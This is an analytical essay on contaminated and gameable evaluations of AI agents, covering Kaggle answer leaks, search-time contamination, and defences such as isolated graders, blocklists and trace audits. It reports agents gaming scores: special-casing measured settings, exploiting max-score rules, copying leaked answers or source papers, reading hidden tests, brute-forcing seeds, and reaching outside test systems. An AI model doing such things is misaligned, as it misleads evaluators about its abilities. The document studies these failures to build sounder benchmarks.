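The argument from similarity is also weaker for agents that write their own programs, because a program can be written to detect the test. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models repeatedly improve programs for graphics chips. The programs were supposed to work at any setting, but the search measured them only at certain settings, which the models could see. Of 53 programs that became faster at the measured settings, 16 did not speed up similarly at a setting withheld until the end. Two of the 16 fell short only because the hardware could not run them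 any faster. In a typical failure, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for the measured case. The program became eight times as fast there but 10% slower than the original at the withheld setting.

The models wrote special cases without being asked to cheat, because the search kept whichever program scored higher and a special case was an easy way to raise the score. But most improvements did carry over, and these models had much richer feedback than a Kaggle entrant, including the speed at each setting.

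The voting attack also works better on small tests. With 100 random lists, it gets about 52% on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, compared with 71% on 100 questions. Kaggle contests often have thousands of test examples, but day-long agent tasks are expensive to write and run, so a test may contain a hundred or fewer. In an early version of one EdgeBench task, agents wrote a controller for a simulated walking robot, and the controller was always scored on the same course, so the test had, in effect, a single question. One controller scored 301.5 on that course but averaged about 12 over 100 others.

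The Ladder explanation requires agents to ignore small differences in score, and whether they do may depend on how many submissions they have. In *AutoMark* (2026), agents designed watermarks, which are statistical marks hidden in text written by a language model. In one run, the first agent had 11 submissions and used 10 of them in about four hours on one scheme and its variants. With one submission left, the agents that followed tested 15 new schemes themselves before submitting one. The second run followed a similar pattern. Having few submissions left seems to have made agents use the server more carefully, though two runs are weak evidence.

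Kaggle's entrants have another reason for restraint, because a team that overfits the public score can lose on the private one. Many agent tests lack this penalty. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), EdgeBench's final score for a run is the highest score the hidden judge gave any version of the agent's work. In one development run, an agent playing the computer game NetHack noticed that more variable results gave it a better chance of a high maximum, and it removed a setting that had kept its program's play consistent. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Scoring the chosen program again on fresh games would have removed most of the benefit.

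After finding these problems, ByteDance's researchers limited the number of submissions, required waiting periods between them, combined errors that had revealed individual targets, and scored variable tasks on several hidden courses. One-bit feedback is more restrictive. The results of Bertran and colleagues suggest that it need not hurt an honest agent's performance, at least when the agent has plenty of training data to practise on.

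A server that reports only whether the score improved returns one bit per submission, which is still enough to extract a small answer key. On the register test, a developer who changes one answer at a time can learn every answer in about 100 submissions. Bertran and colleagues also stop the server after seven improvements, counting the first submission as one. With that rule, the developer would learn about a dozen answers before the server stopped responding.

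## Answers that an agent can find on the web

Submission limits, private splits and the Ladder all restrict what entrants can learn from the server that holds the answer key. None of them helps if the answers are also public elsewhere. Two winning Kaggle teams used public answers years before AI agents could search the web, one with the organisers' knowledge and the other secretly.

### Looking up links on Flickr

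From November 2010 to January 2011, Kaggle ran a contest in *link prediction*, the task of guessing which members of a social network are connected. The organisers had copied part of a real network, with about 1.1 million members and 7.2 million links, and replaced the members' names with random numbers. Entrants had to judge which of 8,960 pairs of members were linked. Half were real links that the organisers had removed from the data, and the rest were fakes. During the contest, forum users disclosed that the network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site where anyone could see who had listed whom as a contact.

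Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, explain how they used this to win. They collected about 164 million links from Flickr and then had to match the numbered members to Flickr users. They started with the most popular members, because the same people were popular in both copies. For each pair of these members, they measured how much their followers overlapped, and they looked for matches that gave similar overlaps in both copies. In a blog post with the same title (2011), Narayanan recalls staring at a page of these numbers for a couple of hours before writing down the matches, ten of which were enough to start.

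A program then spread the matches outwards. For a numbered member, let X be the set of neighbours that already had names. For a Flickr user, let Y be the corresponding set. The program calculated

similarity = |X ∩ Y| / √(|X| · |Y|),

where |X| is the number of people in X. If each set has three people and two of them are in both, the similarity is 2/3. At first the program accepted a match only if the similarity was at least 0.5, at least four neighbours agreed, and the runner-up was at least 0.2 behind. Each new match then helped to identify others.

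Once the team had names for both members of a test pair, it could check on Flickr whether the link existed. The matches covered 64.7% of the test pairs and were right for 95.2% of those. For the final entry, the team dropped its least certain matches. If a member had several possible names, the team accepted an answer only when all the names gave the same one. These lookups settled about three-quarters of the pairs. The team trained a prediction program on some of the looked-up answers and used it for the remaining pairs.

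The winning entry scored 0.981. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. The runners-up scored 0.969 by prediction alone. Nobody could have told from such a small gap that the winners had looked up most of their answers. The winners had written to the organisers as soon as they had a clear lead and offered to withdraw, but the organisers accepted the method.

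### The PetFinder contest

In 2019 a Kaggle contest asked entrants to predict how quickly pets would find a home, based on their listings on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian adoption site. The winning team received $10,000. Nine months later Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian student who had come sixth, was helping the site use the winning programs when he found test answers hidden in the winners' code. Sarah Khatry of the software company DataRobot writes that the team had collected them from PetFinder.my. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* gives either Kaggle or PetFinder.my as the likely source.

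The team had disguised the answers as ordinary identifiers and hidden the code that read them in functions with generic names such as "process". Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible.

Minixhofer calculated that without the answers the team would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. Vice reports that the winning score was 0.912 out of 1, but also that the team inserted a stolen answer for only one pet in ten, which the site's founder, Andy Koh, said was to keep the score "realistic". These figures are hard to reconcile, because correcting a tenth of the predictions would close only about a tenth of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect score, which gives about 0.48.

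Narayanan and colleagues had warned of this kind of fraud in 2011. A contest can require winners to hand over their code, which would catch somebody who only looked up answers but might not catch somebody who trained a program on those answers to gain a small lead. A winning program has so many adjustable parameters that the answers' influence is hard to see. An agent's trace is better evidence than its code because the trace records the visit to the page containing the answers.

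### When the test itself turns up in a search

*Search-time contamination* happens when an agent searches the web during a test run and finds the test's own questions or answers. Narayanan's team needed its own copy of Flickr and a new matching method to look up its answers. An agent may need only one search, because people have posted many AI tests online with their answers.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named the problem and made an early attempt to measure it. Its definition covers only material derived from the test, such as somebody's copy of it, so an encyclopedia article that states the same fact doesn't count.

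Three search agents from the company Perplexity were tested on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions written by experts; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The agents' searches returned a copy of the test on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of HLE questions, between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA attempts, and about 1% of SimpleQA questions. In one trace, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the copy and switched to the copy's answer.

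These rates are rough because the check examined only web addresses. It missed every copy on other sites and any on Hugging Face with an unexpected name. It could also flag unrelated pages, since for HLE it searched Hugging Face addresses for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". The rates depend on the search tool too. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

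When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If the 15% means percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face added about 0.5 points to the whole HLE score, or 13 questions out of 2,500. That could change the order of two nearly equal agents, but it is much smaller than the 2.2-point gap on HLE between two of OpenAI's models at the time.

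Older tests can leak much more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* examined six sets of medical questions, many of them from licensing or entrance exams that students discuss online. The researchers mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose traces are fully visible. They sorted what the agent found into the three grades described earlier, from a suspicious web address to the question with its answer. A language model judged whether a page gave away the answer. On one set that humans had also labeled, it caught 83% of such cases and raised no false alarms.

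The table combines the study's counts for every question on which the agent found the answer. The last column covers questions for which no search returned a suspicious address.

| Test set | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when found | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy with no suspicious address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 95% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 98% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
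| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 89% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| HLE, biomedical part | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 74% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

According to the study, accuracy exceeds 95% once the agent has found an answer, however hard the test is. The table supports this for the easier sets, but on MedXpertQA the agent still got about a quarter of the questions wrong after finding an answer. The agent can misuse an answer it finds. For example, websites sometimes list the options in a different order from the test, which at first misled the agent in some runs.

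Publishing traces lets others check for leaks but may also cause new ones. Han and colleagues released their complete logs and point out that published logs can spread test data beyond its original source. An organiser could instead show the traces privately to an auditor.

### Whether the leaked questions were easier

How much leaks affect scores is harder to establish than how often they occur. The medical study puts the inflation at up to 4%, for the HLE questions. This matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on those for which it encountered no suspicious web address (20.8%). But the same subtraction gives −2.9 points for MedMCQA, which would mean that leaks made the agent less accurate on the test where it found by far the most answers.

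The subtraction assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, as the researchers state. But the leaked questions could be harder than the rest, because an agent searches longer on a hard question and so has more chances to come across a copy. They could also be easier, because people may copy well-known questions more often, and an agent may have seen those in training.

Suppose agent A would score 70 on the 100-question shipping-register test without finding any answers online. Now suppose it finds 20 of the answers online and gets 19 of those 20 questions right.

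| | Leaked questions are hard | Leaked questions are easy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest accuracy on the 20 leaked questions | 40% | 90% |
| Honest accuracy on the other 80 | 77.5% | 65% |
| Apparent advantage on leaked questions | 17.5 points | 30 points |
| Real gain in the total score | 11 points | 1 point |

The comparison suggests a larger effect in the second case, where the leak hardly mattered.

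In the Flickr contest, the leaked questions were easier than the rest. One prediction method that Narayanan and colleagues tried followed chains of up to four links and used no looked-up answers. It scored 0.924 on the whole test but only 0.865 on the pairs the team couldn't look up. Members with few contacts were hard to identify, and their links were also hard to predict.

In the medical study, the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 HLE questions. Those answers could have raised its score by at most 2 points, so the rest of the 4-point difference must come from undetected leaks or from differences between the questions.

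Leaked answers probably raised the agent's score on MedMCQA, even though the subtraction gives a negative number. The agent found leaked answers to 507 questions and got about 95% of those questions right. If it would have got 72.5% of them right without the leaks, which was its accuracy with web search switched off, the leaks raised its total score by about 5.4 points. The estimate falls to 2.5 points if we instead assume 84.4%, its accuracy on questions where it saw a suspicious address but no leaked text. Search raised the score by nearly 15 points in all, so most of the improvement probably came from legitimate sources.

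The researchers also compared the agent's provisional answers just before and just after it found a leak. On MedMCQA, the share of right answers rose from 19% to 79% in a single step. But they counted a missing provisional answer as wrong, so part of the increase may come from runs in which the agent had not yet given one.

A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score when the agent can already answer nearly all the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

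The most reliable method is to rerun the same questions with the leak removed, as Han and colleagues did when they blocked Hugging Face. Because each question is compared with itself, differences in difficulty don't affect the result. The method underestimates the effect if other copies remain, and overestimates it if the blocked site also held useful material unrelated to the test.

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic had reported a score of 86.81% for a team of agents running its model Claude Opus 4.6. An improved check then flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still solved eight of them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lowered the score to 86.57%.

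If the company had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen to 85.94%. It did this for a single agent, where it marked three flagged answers wrong without running them again, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking answers wrong takes less work and discourages developers from tolerating leaks, but it understates what the agent can do. Running them again gives a better estimate of ability. Both methods correct only flagged answers.

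### What each defence costs

An organiser can try to keep the agent away from leaked answers with a *blocklist*, a list of sites or pages that its search tool may not return. The rest of the web stays available, so the agent works under nearly normal conditions. But the organiser can only block pages they know about. The institute with the shipping register could block its own conference page, but it would probably overlook a transcription on the site of a small history society.

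*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that relies on a blocklist. Agents have to label millions of examples on a small budget, for instance by judging whether 2.6 million products match shoppers' searches. They need the internet to download software and small models, but the correct labels are online too. The researchers sent all traffic through a program that blocked pages hosting the datasets and any models that others had trained on those labels. Because the list might have gaps, an AI judge also audited every run.

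The ban on ready-made models makes this test less realistic, because a company with millions of products to label would gladly use a model already trained for the job. The researchers had to forbid this because such a model has learned from the answer key, and downloading one would not show whether an agent can build its own.

A search tool can block pages by date, without needing a list of them. Han and colleagues excluded everything published from the day a test came out. They assumed that older pages cannot contain the test and that its questions need no newer information. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Perplexity's strongest agent on HLE. Some of the excluded pages were probably copies or discussions of the test, but others may have been newer, better explanations of old facts, so the fall doesn't measure leakage alone. The filter also depends on correct dates, which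 many pages lack. A date limit would be useless for an agent that has to find recent news.

Researchers must request access to a *gated dataset* or accept conditions before they can download it. Gating keeps the evaluation realistic because the agent can still use the whole web, but it makes outside checks of the test more cumbersome. It also fails as soon as one person with access posts a copy. HLE and GPQA were already gated on Hugging Face, and the copies that Han and colleagues found came from other users.

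Test designers often add a *canary string*, an unusual piece of text that developers can search for when they remove tests from their training data. Some people who copied HLE and GPQA cut the string out. Even an intact string would not stop a search agent from opening a copied page unless the search tool was programmed to look for it.

The strictest defence replaces the web with a *fixed document collection*, like those used at TREC. Chen, Ma and colleagues built one for BrowseComp, described in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's model o3 each question together with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. To make the search harder, the researchers added pages that Google returned for simpler versions of the questions. The finished collection has 100,195 documents.

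When every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents, results stay comparable from one year to the next. An organiser can also check a collection of 100,000 documents for copies of the test, which nobody can do for the whole web.

The collection is much less realistic than the web, however. Only 830 of the 1,266 questions remain. Chen and colleagues dropped 124 because o3 produced no usable evidence, 137 because they could not download a page that it cited, and most of the others because the students could not complete the evidence. Questions for which an AI model had already found support are therefore overrepresented. With about six supporting documents per question, roughly one document in 20 helps to answer some question on the test, a far higher share than on the web. The collection also contains only text, so agents don't face interactive pages, videos or awkward PDFs.

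Scores also depend heavily on the program that searches the collection. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.9% with a standard word-matching program and 70.1% with a neural one. With live Google search it got 59.9%, so a fixed collection can be harder or easier than the web. Researchers can compare agents fairly by giving them all the same search program, but the scores then don't predict how well a commercial agent will do with its own.

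A fixed collection of documents also doesn't remove answers that a model learned in training. Without any documents, GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions correctly and o3 about 20%, while every other model answered fewer than 8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's two models may have trained on BrowseComp. Another possibility is that the two models know more, though BrowseComp's designers chose facts that are hard to find.

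Restricting an agent to reputable sources is not enough either, because a collection that is safe for one test can contain the source of another. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to rely on curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to the medical study's 100 MedQA questions. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed.

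### Whether looking up the answer is cheating

Some of these restrictions may seem misguided. People use search agents to save themselves work, so an agent that finds a published answer has arguably done its job. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Users want a correct answer and don't mind how the agent gets it.
2. Finding a published answer takes skill.
3. An agent that finds the answers to a test will also find the answers its users need.
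4. A score should therefore count answers that the agent found on the web.

The claim about users is mostly true. A doctor who asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy would rather have the published finding than reasoning from chemistry. But users do care about the method when they need to check the answer, and a file on Hugging Face that lists option C as correct is a poor basis for a medical decision.

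Finding the answer takes more skill in some cases than in others. Narayanan's team had to develop a new matching method, and the organisers recognised its novelty. An agent that pastes a question into a search box and opens the first result has shown very little skill. Agents may also differ because of their tools, as when one company's search can read Hugging Face previews and another's cannot.

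The argument is weakest when applied to what users need. A copy of HLE is online because somebody wrote an exam and somebody else posted it, but nobody has posted an answer key to the questions a user will ask tomorrow. PetFinder.my wanted predictions for pets that were still waiting for a home, and its site could not yet show when anyone would adopt them. Khatry objects that the winning entry was accurate only inside the contest. Narayanan's matches had the same limitation, since a record of existing links does not show which members of a social network will connect next year.

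Other lookups do carry over to real use. If an agent answers a medical question by finding the clinical trial that settles it, it can do the same for a doctor. A rule allowing any page that would exist even if nobody had written the test would exclude the copy of HLE and allow the trial, but it would also let the agent copy answers to MedQA. MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams, and students would share those questions and answers online even if no AI researcher had ever used them. A doctor, however, will seldom find a patient's case on an exam-preparation site.

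A better rule is to allow a page only if the agent could expect to find a similar one for a new question of the same kind. This rule allows the clinical trial and excludes the HLE copy and the exam site. It also explains why the transcribed shipping register is a leak in a test of reading handwriting but not in a test of archival research.

The rule is hard to apply when a question was written from a particular paper, as with Valyu and PubMedQA. A doctor will often find a paper on the subject, but rarely one whose conclusion answers the question word for word. The organiser could ask questions that require two or more papers, so that no single page contains the answer.

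Counting found answers toward a score makes sense only in tests of search, and only when the answers come from pages of a kind that users could also find. Han and colleagues argue that HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA are not tests of search. These tests were designed to measure knowledge and reasoning, and their scoring gives no credit for searching well. For search agents, Han and colleagues recommend BrowseComp and similar tests. Even on BrowseComp, an agent that opens a copy of the answer key skips the search that the question was meant to require.

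An agent that has web search and no instructions about sources breaks no rule when it opens a copy of the test, so it isn't cheating, but its score is still contaminated. The PetFinder winners cheated because they concealed what they had done and took the prize, whereas Narayanan's team told the organisers and got their approval.

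## Answers within reach inside the test environment

An agent can find answers on the machine where it is working as well as on the web. Older prediction contests such as Kaggle's had no such leak, because teams build their systems on their own computers and upload predictions, while the answer key stays on Kaggle's server. An agent usually works on a machine that the organiser has set up, and the organiser often grades the work there too. Grading a program involves running it with checks that contain the right results.

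*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks. In one task, the agent has to extend a scripting language so that a user can take every second letter of a word. A hidden check runs the new feature on "abcdef" and compares the result with "ace". An agent that reads the check can pass it by writing a program that returns "ace" for "abcdef", without building the feature.

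A project's version history can also reveal the answer. Many programming tests start from a real repair to public software. The organiser restores the version before the repair and asks the agent to fix the same problem. If the full history is still on the machine, the agent can look up the original developers' repair. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell which software flaws are exploitable, therefore gives the agent a single snapshot of each project without its history. The agent works in a *container*, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs, and the answers stay outside it.

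Programming contests for people have long had to run untrusted code. But Houlamy and colleagues point out that a contestant submits one program, while an agent returns a whole machine that it has been free to change.

### When a score supports a claim

In July 2026 Shao and colleagues proposed that a test score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needed that ability to earn the score. An agent can violate this condition without breaking any rule. For example, storing a result for later use is good programming, but it can invalidate a test of speed.

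They break a failure into three steps. First, the test *exposes* a shortcut, such as a readable answer file. Then the agent *uses* it. Finally, the grader credits the result, which makes the score *misleading*. An auditor needs evidence for each step, because one can occur without the next. AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, includes one in which the agent must write a fast program to match records from two tables. The organisers had worked out the expected results in advance and left them in a folder that the agent could read. The agent never opened the folder and wrote a genuine program, so its score was valid despite the flaw in the test.

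A score can also mislead when the agent has used no tricks. In WildClawBench, a test of everyday computer work, an agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The grader marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it full marks.

Shao and colleagues measure the damage as a gap,

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If agent A opens an answer file on the shipping-register test, it scores 100% instead of its honest 70%, and G is 0.30. Since a leak adds less to a strong agent's score, a small gap may only mean that the agent found the test easy.

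To calculate G, an auditor needs a believable value for S_intended, for example from rerunning the task after a repair. Shao and colleagues had such a value for five cases, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00. The five include the empty summary, which had the gap of 1.00, and the lookup table that an EdgeBench agent built from returned errors. These cases show how wrong a score can be, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to give a typical gap.

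### The audit of 15 benchmarks

Shao and colleagues then audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. A program first flagged suspicious moments in each trace, such as the opening of a private file. A language model, GPT-5.5, examined each one separately and had to cite the exact records showing exposure, use and credit. Another check confirmed that the cited records existed.

| Tests | Traces | Positive | Selection of traces |
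|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | successful runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | one per task |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual; Terminal-Bench; WildClawBench | 478 | 5.7% to 21.7% | preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE, NL2Repo-Bench, DeepSWE, Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 557 | 1.0% to 9.5% | no preselection reported |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test suites | 820 | 0% | no preselection reported |

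The five preselected sets cannot be used to estimate how common shortcuts are on those tests, because the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious. Suspicion is also a poor guide to whether a run has a problem. Even in SWE-bench Verified, the set with the highest share of supported problems, the audit found none in 78% of the suspicious runs.

Frontier Science is an OpenAI test of scientific research tasks. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, made 960 attempts and passed 494 times. The audit found a shortcut in 331 of the passing runs, which is 67% of the successes and about a third of all attempts. In most of those runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. If we count every flagged run as a failure, GPT-5.5's pass rate falls from 59% to 21% and Kimi K2.6's from 44% to 13%, which still leaves GPT-5.5 ahead. These lower rates probably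 understate what the models can do, since they might have solved some of those tasks without the paper.

The gap of 0.447 comes from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues present the gap as the effect of removing access to the answer, and say they compared runs on the same tasks. But 0.447 is also exactly the difference between the two groups' averages. If the agents found papers more often for easier questions, part of the gap is due to the difficulty of the questions.

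In AutoLab, 24 tasks (66.7%) had a shortcut within the agent's reach, whether or not the agent took it. In 11 of them the weakness was in the grading procedure, and in eight the agent could see hidden files or settings. One task asks for the smallest neural network that can play a simple board game well. The test positions and their correct labels were both on the agent's machine, so a program could have read the labels and reported a network of size zero. The audit did not establish that the agent did so. Another task asks the agent to search for a short sequence of comparisons that sorts any 16 numbers. The agent wrote down a well-known 60-step solution instead of searching for one, and got full marks.

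The five sets with no positives are somewhat reassuring. Four of them are internal suites, so outsiders can't examine the tasks. The smallest has only 60 traces, and finding no positives in that many is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the detector. People labelled 53 Frontier Science traces and found copying in 38. The detector caught 29 of those, a recall of 0.76. It also flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself, so 29 of its 31 flags were correct, a precision of 0.94. Overall, the detector reported copying in 58% of the sample, while people found it in 72%. If the sample is typical, the 67% copying rate for the whole test is more likely too low than too high.

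### Three exposures and their repairs

The simplest way to expose the answers is to leave them in a file the agent can read. One task in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real projects, is to repair Ansible, a program for managing many computers at once. The repaired version and the hidden tests were in the agent's container. The agent extracted and ran the tests, confirmed that its own files were identical to the repaired ones, and submitted the original developers' repair. The remedy is to keep the tests and the solution in a separate environment that the agent cannot read.

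That remedy would not have helped with another SWE-bench Pro task, whose name included the identifier of the public change that solved it. The agent downloaded the project from the web and found the change in its history. To prevent this, the organiser has to disguise where the task came from or block the sites that host the project.

In the second case, the answer leaked through the order of the variables rather than a hidden file. In *causal discovery*, a program receives measurements of several variables and has to work out which ones influence which. Rainfall and river levels rise together, for example, and the measurements alone may not show which causes the other. One MLS-Bench task used invented data, and its generator always listed causes before their effects. A program that assumed this order did not have to work out any directions from the measurements, and its score rose from 0.018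 to 0.639. The organiser can fix the task by shuffling the variables before handing them over.

The third case is a speed test, also from MLS-Bench. The grader ran the agent's program three times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. A program could store its results during the warm-up and look them up during the timed run. The lookup took about 0.009 milliseconds, far less than any real calculation needs. The organiser can prevent this by using new inputs for the timed run or clearing the program's memory first. New inputs are safer because the organiser may not know every place where a program can store a result.

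Shao and colleagues constructed the second and third cases as probes, so they don't measure how often agents do this unprompted. They matter because the submitted programs look legitimate. Assuming an order among variables is a normal step in causal research, and most fast programs store results. To see anything wrong, a reviewer would have to know how the organiser made the data or how the timer worked.

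### Keeping the agent and the grader apart

The usual defence is to hold the answers in a second container. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to build another agent that can solve problems in mathematics, science or programming. The answers stay in an evaluation container, which runs the new agent and returns limited feedback on practice questions. Scoring on the real test questions requires a password, which the organisers put into the first agent's container only after development time ends.

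Withholding material until the end works only if none of the agent's programs are still running, since one left in the background could read whatever arrives later. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior engineering work, stops any processes the agent has left behind before copying its scoring rubric into the container. Its grader also ignores instruction files in the workspace, in case the agent has written some for the grader to follow.

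A second container still leaves a difficulty. The grader has to run the agent's program, and if the checks run alongside it, the program can interfere with them or report a pass that never happened. Houlamy and colleagues designed a system called SplitBench to prevent this. On the scripting task it works as follows:

1. The agent writes its program in its own container and stops.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed, but only from the folders meant for its work.
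3. It adds them to a fresh copy of the original machine, which has no network access.
4. A grader outside that machine sends in a test input, "abcdef".
5. The machine runs the agent's program and sends back the output.
6. The grader compares the output with "ace", which has never been on the machine.

The agent's program may take over the entire testing machine, but it still has to produce "ace", and a false report of success has no effect. (For most DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench makes an exception and accepts the machine's own report on whether old features still work.)

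Moving existing tests to this design seems cheap. AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. When Houlamy and colleagues graded the same work both ways, the verdicts agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Most of the tasks that could not be converted required a running service or special privileges, or set a speed target. A speed test like the one with the repeated inputs therefore needs a separate fix.

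During the conversions, the agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because a conversion counted as finished only when it rejected every attack written for it. In a later, more informative trial, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each converted task without solving it. It passed in 42 of 168 completed attempts when it had the grading code but not the answers, and in 22 of 139 when it had only a general description of the system.

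None of those 64 passes came from a flaw in the separation itself. In 47 of them, the model exploited weak checks that SplitBench had inherited. For example, one task asks how many tokens a dataset contains, but its check only tests whether the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so the model wrote a file containing every number below ten million. Another 12 passes relied on answers that were already public. In three, the model's program faked the behaviour being checked. The last two came from conversion errors, including a chess task where a comment in the grading code revealed the best move. One AI agent had written that conversion and another had reviewed it, but neither caught the comment.

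The trial did not test whether the model could break out of the containers, because it had instructions not to. This gap matters because agents under evaluation did reach systems outside the test in 2026, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. An organiser who relies on separation also has to keep the underlying software patched and the machine away from anything valuable.

### Answers generated for each run

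An organiser can also make the answer new every time, so that an old copy is useless. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether programming agents remember instructions from earlier sessions. In the first session, a reviewer might tell the agent to mark all exported files with a random string. In the third, the agent has to write code that uses the string, which no longer appears in the task. The agent cannot have learned the string in training and has practically no chance of guessing it.

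Singh also ran the test on an agent with no memory of earlier sessions, which directly applies Shao and colleagues' condition. That agent should fail, and it passed only 21 of 180 attempts. But 18 of those passes came from two groups of tasks that it passed every time, so those tasks did not need memory. It passed 3 of the other 162 attempts. Other organisers could easily run the same check by removing the ability they want to measure and seeing whether the score drops sharply.

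Even random answers have to be hidden from the agents. In Singh's first set of results, the agents could read files outside their own folder, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh discarded those results and repeated the experiment in containers without these files, then planted a marker file outside the containers and confirmed that the agents could not read it. The containers still had a network connection, so they protected only the files.

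The *seed*, the number a computer starts from when it generates random values, needs the same care. Shao and colleagues describe a test in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. One probe found the seed by trying about 200,000 candidates until one reproduced the first round. It could then calculate every payout in advance, and it scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for an honest strategy. SplitBench's operators choose a new secret seed for each run, and they should pick it from a range too large to search.

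Random generation suits invented data better than facts, because the institute cannot change what a ship carried in 1860. It could instead answer questions about 5,000 ships and draw 100 of them at random for each run. A leaked file of 100 old answers would then cover about two questions on the next test. The historians would have to do 50 times as much work, and scores would vary a little more because some draws are harder than others.

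### Checking submissions and traces

Some failures can be prevented just by checking the submission. The empty summary would have scored zero if the grader had denied credit to a submission it had already marked invalid. But strict checks also reject good work. In one of the wrongly failed runs that Dong and colleagues found, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a web forum and got no credit.

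*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training an agent in many test-like environments, gives a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. After auditing training runs, the agent's developers fixed leaks of answers, scoring rubrics or test names in 60 environments, and recoverable solutions in 14. In 23 environments, they fixed results that the grader had hidden or false alarms such as blocks on honest work. False alarms do extra harm in training because the model learns from a mistaken score of zero as if its work had been bad.

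A submission can also be perfect because the agent copied the answers. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match customer records belonging to the same person. One agent built a program that compared the records. Another found the test's public source files, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. A grader in its own isolated environment gave both full marks. Nothing in the second agent's file showed where the answers came from, so only a record of the run could distinguish the two.

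Zheng and colleagues found that grading in a separate environment removes most of the exposure to four of the seven kinds of weakness they track. None of the six isolation measures they examined helped when a grader treated a crash as a pass or when an agent got the correct answer by a forbidden method.

An agent can distort its own account more easily than any other part of the record, so what an audit can find depends on who kept the record. Zheng and colleagues' system collects evidence from the machine that hosts the test, such as file access, network requests and the source of the final score. It was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that used a shortcut from runs that merely had one available, while a detector that read only the agent's transcript was 36% accurate. The second figure is so low that the detector's design was probably also at fault, especially as Shao and colleagues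 did much better with stored traces, submissions and grader output.

An organiser can make it easier to detect when an agent uses leaked answers by planting some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts a folder of reference solutions in each task, with a note explaining what it contains. The organiser knows exactly which files to watch and can tell with little doubt whether an agent used them. In one run, the model Kimi K3 wrote "JACKPOT!" when it found the solutions. This method measures how readily an agent takes a shortcut, but it cannot detect leaks that nobody planted.

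### Prevention or detection

Prevention should come first, because a detector's errors remain in the scores. With a recall of 0.76, an audit misses about a quarter of the runs that used a shortcut. Its precision also depends on how common shortcuts are. In the labelled Frontier Science sample, most runs copied, and two of the 12 honest runs were wrongly flagged. At the same rates, in a test where only 100 of 1,000 runs used a shortcut, the detector would catch 76 of those and wrongly flag 150 of the 900 honest runs, so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate is probably much lower on other tests, since the same method flagged none of the 820 traces in the five clean sets. An organiser should measure that rate on each new test before removing any results.

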